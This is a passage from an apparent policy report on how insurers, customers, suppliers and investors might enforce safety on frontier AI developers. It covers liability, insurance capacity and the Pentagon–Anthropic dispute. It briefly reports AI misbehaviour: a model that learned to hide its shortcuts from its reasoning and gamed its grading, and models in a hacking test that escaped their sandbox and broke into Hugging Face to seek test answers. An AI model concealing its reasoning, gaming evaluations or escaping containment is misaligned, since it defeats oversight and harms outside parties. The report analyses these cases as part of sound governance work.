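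The model had become less likely to mention its shortcuts in its reasoning. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have missed more than a third of them, instead of about a ninth, and would have seen what looked like a large improvement. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

INPO keeps its reports confidential for much the same reason. Counterparties could create the same problem by accident. If an insurer raised a developer's premium whenever its models' reasoning mentioned cheating, the developer could cut its premium by training the models not to mention it. The insurer would do better to base the premium on what the models did and use their reasoning only for investigations.

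The finding comes from one accidental run, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Google also reported, more reassuringly, that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its own grading. Outsiders know about the mistake only because Google chose to publish it. A developer that made the same mistake without noticing could, in good faith, show an inspector much cleaner reasoning than before.

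### Certificates for AI products

Insurers can more easily assess the products that other companies build on these models, such as an airline's customer-service agent. Such a product has a narrow purpose, so testers can try a fair sample of what customers will ask. Its failures are also frequent and cheap enough for insurers to learn from. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount fare.

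AIUC, the insurer that employs Trout, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. It covers risks such as customer data leaks, harmful answers, invented facts and vulnerability to attack. An outside auditor checks the company's controls once a year, and at least every three months testers try to make the product misbehave. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs insured its agents in 2026 after testers ran thousands of simulated attacks.

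This is a better inspection than most merchants get under the card data standard, because it happens more often and tests what the product does as well as what the company has written down. An insurer that writes the policy also loses money if the tests are too easy. But AIUC wants to sell both the standard and the insurance, so it has some reason not to fail too many customers.

A certificate shows that a product, with its particular filters and permissions, resisted a given set of attacks on a given date. It is much weaker evidence about the underlying model's developer. A product may pass because the firm selling it added good filters or gave the agent no access to payments, or fail because that firm was careless with a sound model. If the developer replaces the model the following month, the certificate is out of date until the product is tested again.

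The test also doesn't cover most of what a counterparty would need to know about a frontier developer. An airline's chatbot can pass every check even if the developer of the model behind it guards its weights poorly or gives an unreleased model too much freedom on its internal network.

Product insurers could still learn something about developers by comparing the companies they insure. If the same attack succeeds against 200 products that have different filters but use the same model, the fault is probably in the model. An insurer covering all 200 might discover the fault before the developer does, and could charge more to insure products that use that model. The evidence would mostly concern everyday failures, though, because people using a product such as an airline's chatbot rarely ask it for help making a weapon.

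## Who would bear the loss from a frontier AI accident?

The victims of an accident bear its cost first, and they are left with whatever they can't recover from someone else. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had spent about four days inside its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models. According to CSIS, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

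Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case in September. Unless the companies settle, Hugging Face will bear the cost itself or have to persuade a court that OpenAI owes it compensation.

### What the law leaves open

In the United States, the victim of an AI accident would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. Courts judge this partly by an industry's customs, and frontier developers have few established ones. A product liability claim would be easier for victims, who would have to prove a defect but not carelessness, but courts haven't decided whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability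 claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on it.

Even a careless developer might not owe the full loss. If a criminal uses a model to build a weapon, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Many American courts also refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses. After a gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for months, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. An AI failure that halted payments or deliveries across the country could cause mostly losses of this kind.

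European law is not much clearer. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, but CSIS points out that the old rules produced few successful claims. British law usually doesn't treat AI as a product, so a British victim would have to prove negligence.

An insurer therefore has to guess both how likely an accident is and how much of the damage a court would make the developer pay for.

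### Contracts and indemnities

Business customers' contracts with the developer mostly limit what the customers can recover. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers have similar terms. A company that pays $500,000 a year and loses $3 million when an AI agent wrecks its records could recover at most $500,000.

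The terms are more generous on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, in effect insuring them against lawsuits over what the model produces. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities. The developers do not offer customers this protection against claims over a death, a cyberattack or discrimination in hiring.

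### What cover do developers have?

Little is publicly known about AI developers' insurance. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the insurance broker Aon, though the newspaper's sources disagreed about the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using their investors' money to settle lawsuits.

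Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books, a dispute in which nobody was hurt. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. Semafor says some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and Sellers confirms that insurance did not pay the full amount.

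In October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than its insurance would cover. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover such harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

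Companies list many remote dangers in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic tried and failed to buy a huge policy. But Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, which earns money by arranging such cover, has also said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can have tax advantages, but it is poorly placed to enforce safety norms because the developer controls it and bears its losses. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the risk could scrutinize the developer more closely.

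An invented example shows how the cost of an accident might spread. Suppose a faulty update to a popular model causes AI agents at 2,000 companies to corrupt their records. The companies lose $6 billion, and outsiders such as their suppliers lose another $4 billion. The companies paid the developer an average of $500,000 each over the past year, so together they can recover at most $1 billion from it. Assume they recover the full amount and their own insurers pay them another $1 billion. Courts order the developer, which has $300 million of insurance, to pay the outsiders half of their losses.

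| Who pays in the end | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business users | $4.0 billion | 40% |
| Developer and its shareholders | $2.7 billion | 27% |
| Outsiders | $2.0 billion | 20% |
| Business users' insurers | $1.0 billion | 10% |
| Developer's insurers | $0.3 billion | 3% |

If better testing cut the yearly chance of this accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would prevent an expected $50 million of damage a year. The developer's insurers would save only $1.5 million of that. At $10,000 a person-week, they could afford about five inspections the size of METR's at Anthropic with that money. But they would have little reason to refuse to insure the developer if they earned more than $1.5 million a year from its business.

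### Why insurers hold back

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss from a single event and on how much less the insurer knows than its customer.

The largest possible loss is a problem because so many companies rely on the same few models. Kalinich worries that one developer's mistake could cause "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once. Suppose an insurer sells $25 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of a total loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims in an average year, or $250 million. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which here means about $475 million.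 If all 1,000 companies use the same model and fail together, the average cost is still $250 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $25 billion in the other, so it would need more than fifty times as much capital.

Conventional software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models such outages for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

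Insurers also lack a useful record of claims. CSIS lists losses and claims from false or fabricated AI content that range from C$812 at Air Canada to a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. Arup, an engineering firm, lost $25 million to criminals who deceived it with fake video of its executives. Copyright cases can cost much more, as Anthropic's did. Averaging such figures does little to help insurers predict the next claim. Cumulative American lawsuits involving generative AI also rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Developers have kept some of their most capable models from general release, so underwriters can't test them.

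Standard policies would exclude many of the worst accidents even if insurers were comfortable with AI. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a foreign government's hackers used a model to shut down a power grid, an insurer could refuse to pay under both the warlike-acts and infrastructure exclusions. Policies also limit the payment for any one error, usually to far less than the limit for a whole year.

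### Excluding AI, or covering it by name

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. The wording comes from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

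Some insurers want to go further. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was used. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

It is hard to tell how many customers have lost cover. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved most requests. But approval allows insurers to use the exclusions without requiring them to, and AIG, which filed, has no current plans to do so. An insurance lawyer told Jergler in July that the extent of use might not be clear until customers renewed their policies.

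Many policies don't mention AI, and insurers may have to pay for AI accidents under the policies' general wording. Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. In a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in cover of this kind, which insurers had not priced. AIUC sells an alternative, so it has an interest in the finding. If the estimate is roughly right, insurers already bear a share of the losses, but this gives them no influence because they never asked their customers about AI.

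A few insurers explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a model's error rate rises above an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as invented facts, and AIUC covers up to $50 million. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that companies using such services probably need the coverage most. These insurers can set conditions and check them, but their limits are small, since a $50 million policy would cover only half a percent of the $10 billion accident above.

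### Doing without insurers

Some frontier developers can manage with so little insurance because they are extremely rich. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Trout estimates that any company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage, since the largest single policies are worth a few billion dollars and some companies hold several. Anthropic could pay that amount itself and have $111 billion left.

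A company in this position loses little when an insurer refuses to cover it. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $300 million, so its expected loss is $3 million a year. An insurer might charge $5 million to cover that loss, its own costs and a profit. A small company might pay the extra $2 million to avoid ruin, but Anthropic could lose $300 million without much difficulty. G in the model is therefore close to zero, unless the law makes insurance compulsory.

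BP made a similar choice in the early 1990s, when it stopped buying outside insurance for most large losses. In 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP paid more than $60 billion and sold many of its assets to survive. It had a strong financial reason to prevent the blowout because it would bear most of the cost, but no insurer with billions of dollars at stake had been checking its work.

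Developers do need some insurance. Trout writes that a developer can hardly sell to large companies without ordinary liability and cyber policies. These give an insurer only some leverage, because many insurers sell them. Developers also buy insurance that protects directors and executives when someone sues them personally. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. Directors might refuse to serve without it, so the insurers who sell it could have more influence than the size of the policy suggests. However, a rich founder can sometimes provide the cover instead. Tesla disclosed in 2020 that it had not renewed its directors' policy because the premiums were too high, and that Elon Musk had agreed to provide the cover personally for a year.

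Developers' finances can change quickly. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than six times the amount of that liability on hand. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere had annual revenues of about $100 million or less in 2025, and a $20 billion liability would probably have ruined them.

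Anthropic's cash may also be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If an accident drove customers away, Anthropic could still owe its suppliers much of that money, and victims would have to compete with those suppliers for whatever cash was left.

### Damage that no developer could pay for

In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, a developer with $131 billion could pay for less than 1% of the damage.

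Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents an expected $10 billion of damage a year, five times its cost. But a developer that can lose only its $131 billion would avoid just $131 million a year in expected losses, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would avoid another $20 million, which makes almost no difference.

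Trout points out that this kind of model leaves out the future profits a company would lose by going bankrupt. In this example, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion at stake, counting cash and the value of future profits. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars, so one of them might take the precaution where a smaller company would not.

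Trout also doubts that a shortage of assets is the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident, because they care more about the race for market share. That is an intuition about two people, but Anthropic's share-offering filing supports it a little. According to EconoTimes, the company warned that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. A developer loses money immediately when it releases a model late, but it may never have to pay damages for a rare accident.

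Nobody could collect on an insurance policy after human extinction. Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Trout argues that insurers could still reduce this risk indirectly, because precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make the largest ones less likely. This seems plausible for stolen model weights, since the same security would help against a petty criminal and a terrorist group. The argument is less certain for a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape human control, because smaller accidents might give no warning.

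### Would rivals suffer too?

American nuclear operators policed one another partly because a single accident could turn the public against all of them. Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" could likewise devastate the AI industry. If so, each developer has a reason to care about its rivals' safety, even if they don't share insurance.

This incentive is weaker for AI developers because they compete directly. In 1979 most American utilities sold power in separate territories, so a utility didn't lose customers by helping another run its reactor well. An AI developer that helps a rival may lose business to it, and may gain customers if the rival has an accident.

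In a recent example, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 after another car had hit her, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in the city and expanded to others. Regulators and passengers could evidently distinguish between the two companies, even though both sold rides in AI-driven cars.

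Other developers might find it harder to distance themselves from a much worse accident. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and killed thousands of people, they would struggle to explain why their own models, trained in similar ways, could not do the same. But a government couldn't shut down the whole industry as easily as Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident. People could still use foreign models or run ones they had already downloaded, and many officials would worry about falling behind other countries.

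The largest American developers have a shared safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members share research and information about threats, but it does not inspect them or grade their safety as INPO does with nuclear plants. The utilities created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers have not had an accident on that scale, so it is too early to say whether one would lead them to cooperate or to try to win one another's customers.

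### Would the state pay?

The government would bear much of the cost of a catastrophe whatever the courts decided, through emergency services, health care and lost taxes. It might also rescue the developer. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to take care, which Trout calls "charity hazard". In the pandemic example, a developer with $131 billion saved $131 million a year by taking the precaution. If it expected a 50 percent chance of a rescue that left its money untouched, it would save only about $66 million a year.

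Congress has previously protected companies from liability after a disaster. Ten days after the September 11 attacks, it passed a law limiting the airlines' liability for them to the amount of their insurance. A public fund then paid about $7 billion to the injured and to the families of the dead. The law kept the airlines in business and compensated victims faster than lawsuits would have. But it also gave other companies reason to think that if they were important enough, they might not have to pay for the largest losses.

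A leading AI developer could make a similar case for help. Businesses and government agencies might depend on its models, and if it failed while owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, its suppliers and lenders could fail too. But its customers could move to a competitor. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this argument in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government could guarantee some of the company's borrowing for data centres. He said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other developers would replace one that failed. OpenAI then said it was not seeking a guarantee. This exchange was about loans, not accidents, and a later government facing an actual collapse might decide differently.

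A government rescue needn't protect the people who took the risk. When General Motors was rescued in 2009, its factories kept running, but the old shareholders lost nearly everything and the chief executive had to resign. If an AI developer expected the same treatment, its owners and managers would still have a great deal to lose from an accident. But the government would find it harder to treat a frontier developer this way if it needed the same managers and researchers to regain control of a dangerous model.

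## Could a customer, supplier or investor refuse a frontier AI developer, and would it?

Insurers have little leverage over a developer with $131 billion on hand, but even the richest developer needs customers and computing power, and may need investors again. Most of the public figures on these relationships come from Anthropic, which had to disclose them before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

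### Customers

Anthropic has too many customers for most of them to matter individually. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September, and more than 11,900 brought in at least $100,000. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that rate, a customer that spends $10 million a year provides about 0.015 percent of revenue, and losing a hundred such customers together would reduce revenue by about 1.5 percent.

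*Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) relays a Reuters report that two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that let programmers choose between several companies' models. Such a tool could move many programmers to a rival model at once, although some would probably switch to Anthropic's own coding tool to keep using Claude. The two customers' shares of revenue may also have changed, because Anthropic earned nearly four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

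Customers can leave fairly easily. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter rate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both Claude and OpenAI's models on their cloud platforms (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*), so a company can sometimes change developers without changing cloud platforms. Switching is harder for a company that has built many agents around one model, because it has to test them all again.

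Many buyers have switched AI developers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey of 495 American business buyers in which Anthropic's share of spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025. Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, invests in Anthropic, but the direction of the change is probably right.

Losing a customer hurts a developer only if it can't sell the same computing power to someone else. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than computing under its long contracts. If a customer had left then, Anthropic could have rented less short-term capacity. Customers will have more leverage if demand slows, since Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it sells anything.

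Most buyers also don't seem to be weighing safety norms. Their main complaint in 2026 was cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to problems over data retention, several unpopular Claude models and an impressive new OpenAI model. None of these complaints concerns how well a developer guards its model weights or controls its unreleased models. A customer would struggle to check either, and would bear only a small part of the loss if a thief used stolen weights to attack somebody else.

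### Cloud and chip suppliers

Computing power is much harder to replace than a customer. In early November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud. A week earlier, it had disclosed at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including at least $390 billion from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

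One of these contracts gives some idea of a supplier's leverage. Your AI Reference (2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at a data centre in Memphis, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended it and Anthropic had to pay 50 percent more for the same capacity elsewhere, Anthropic's costs would rise by $7.5 billion a year, or about 11 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic couldn't find the capacity at any price, it would have to ration customers' use or train its next model more slowly.

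Anthropic buys computing from several suppliers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller developer has. One cloud company acting alone could make computing more expensive for Anthropic but probably couldn't stop it from operating, though three or four acting together probably could.

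This spreading protects a developer less from the chip industry. Google and Amazon design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all three. TSMC sells mainly to chip designers and has little direct contact with AI developers, so it would struggle to judge their safety. To put pressure on a developer, it would also have to refuse or impose conditions on some of its own largest customers.

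Cloud companies sometimes exclude customers. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks. It sued, alleging that Amazon was favouring Twitter, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was a tiny customer, so Amazon lost little revenue.

A cloud company that refused Anthropic would give up far more. Computing power is scarce enough that Google could probably resell much of the capacity Anthropic has reserved, but Google would also lose as a shareholder. Amazon is in the same position, and it committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic in April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. One investor raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter, according to accounts quoted by AllMind. In principle, these holdings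 give a supplier a larger loss share, because an accident that ruined the developer would also wipe out the supplier's investment. But announcing that the developer was too dangerous to serve would immediately reduce the value of that investment, while the accident might never happen.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all develop their own models, so each could gain customers by refusing to supply Anthropic. If one of them refused on safety grounds, Anthropic could claim that this was a pretext, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was. Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest. Rolfes says Nvidia backs debt for OpenAI's data centres in return for chip orders, and Nvidia is reportedly developing open models that would compete with Anthropic's.

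### Investors

On most matters, Anthropic's other shareholders can't outvote its founders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on those matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. A separate class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, normally has no vote.

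Unhappy shareholders can still sell. If enough of them did, the share price would fall, and Anthropic would find it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. It does not urgently need more money, because the share offering raised $81 billion, nearly all of which went to the company, and it already had $131 billion. But its computing commitments are more than four times those two sums combined. If revenue grew more slowly than expected, it might have to return to investors, who could then set conditions.

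The founders' control also prevents shareholders from forcing them to take less care. Without it, a fund that wanted faster releases could try to replace the directors.

Voting control does not always decide the outcome, however. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. No investor had the votes to overrule the board. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor and main cloud supplier, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left the board. Microsoft used its considerable leverage to keep the company running as before.

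### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, a large buyer, tried to force Anthropic to drop limits on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had supplied Claude under a contract that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department asked Anthropic to relax these prohibitions and allow any lawful use, but Anthropic refused.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately (Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and issued a directive that, according to internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*, cut it off from "military-related commercial relationships". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that hours later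 OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that decided which missions its software would support. JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* reports an official's statement that the military issues only lawful orders, which implied that it didn't need a contractor's rules as well as the law. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. An officer has good reason to want to know before an operation starts whether the software will work.

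Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI. It said that it had negotiated the limits openly and hidden nothing in its product, and that the Pentagon could have bought from another company if it disliked the terms.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about half a percent of its revenue at the rate it was earning in early 2026. The threat to its other business relationships was much more serious. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic buys computing power from all three. If the Pentagon had forced its contractors to choose between it and Anthropic, Anthropic might have lost suppliers as well as customers. Microsoft was among the organisations that supported Anthropic in court, according to Michigan Public's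 *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

#### The two court cases

The government had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures on March 26. PPC Land quotes her calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Nolan reports that the court largely ruled for Anthropic again in August.

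The second case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government technology purchases. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under this law, so a lawyer quoted by Breaking Defense suggested in March that Judge Lin's order might not affect the second designation.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

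The legal dispute depends largely on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law defines it as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt its use. A hidden flaw planted by a foreign spy clearly fits. The majority held that the definition could also cover a supplier that openly tells its customer what its product won't do, though this is less obvious. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that this reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court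 had not decided by November 20.

#### Did the pressure work?

Anthropic kept its limits, and its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, so any business it lost was small compared with what it gained. This doesn't show that Anthropic could have survived the broadest version of the ban, because Judge Lin had blocked that version. Anthropic also warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead some customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

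The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude with other companies' models, and announced only in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The injunction and the work of removing Claude from military systems may each explain some of the delay. Because OpenAI was willing to supply models, the Pentagon could tolerate the disruption, which made its threat to exclude Anthropic credible.

Only part of this was commercial refusal. Any buyer can turn down a contract whose terms it dislikes, but a private company can't order every federal agency to do the same or invoke a national security law against a supplier. The case still shows that a powerful buyer may use its leverage to weaken a safety limit as well as to impose one. Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude without the limits fits this report's definition of enforcement better than anything the Pentagon did.

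### How a race raises the cost of complying

A developer in a capability race loses a lot by releasing a model later than its rivals, so it also loses a lot by following a safety norm that causes delay. This raises C in the model. Trout calls the contest an existential race for market share and argues that it distorts how developers divide their research spending. Anthropic's filing warns about delays for testing, and Mowshowitz reads it as also claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones.

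An invented example shows how much the cost depends on competitors. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month, but only until a rival matches it. A safety norm requires six more weeks of testing, and the developer's cost of capital is 10 percent a year.

| What rivals do | Extra profit without the delay | Extra profit with the delay | Cost of complying (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
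| The nearest rival is three months behind and also delays by six weeks | $3 billion | $3 billion, six weeks later | About $0.04 billion |
| The nearest rival is three months behind and doesn't delay | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| The nearest rival is one month behind and doesn't delay | $1 billion | None, and customers worth $2 billion leave | $3 billion |

Suppose that a supplier has an even chance of discovering that the developer skipped the testing, and then an even chance of refusing to serve it. The expected penalty is a quarter of G. To make the developer comply, refusal would have to cost it more than $0.15 billion if its rival also delays. If the rival doesn't delay, refusal would have to cost more than $6 billion when the rival is three months behind, and more than $12 billion when it is one month behind. The $7.5 billion loss in the SpaceX example would be enough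 in the first two cases but not the third. Losing a customer that spends $10 million a year wouldn't be enough in any of them.

The example leaves out the developer's own losses from an accident, which would make testing more attractive, and assumes that testing does not improve the product. But it explains why a developer might sincerely support an industry-wide rule and still not follow it alone. Anthropic's chief executive argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage (Amodei 2026).

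### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic accepted some of this cost two months later, on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the start would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values.

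Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety work. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The commitment may delay a model's release by less than it delays the start of training, since Anthropic could make up time later. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try only a 14-day wait for now (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Critics had been pressing the company for more, and on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

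Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, so it is evidence of what a developer may choose to do rather than of private enforcement. The founders' voting control probably made the choice easier. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may explain the rise, but any concern shareholders had about the cost of the delay was too small to prevent it.

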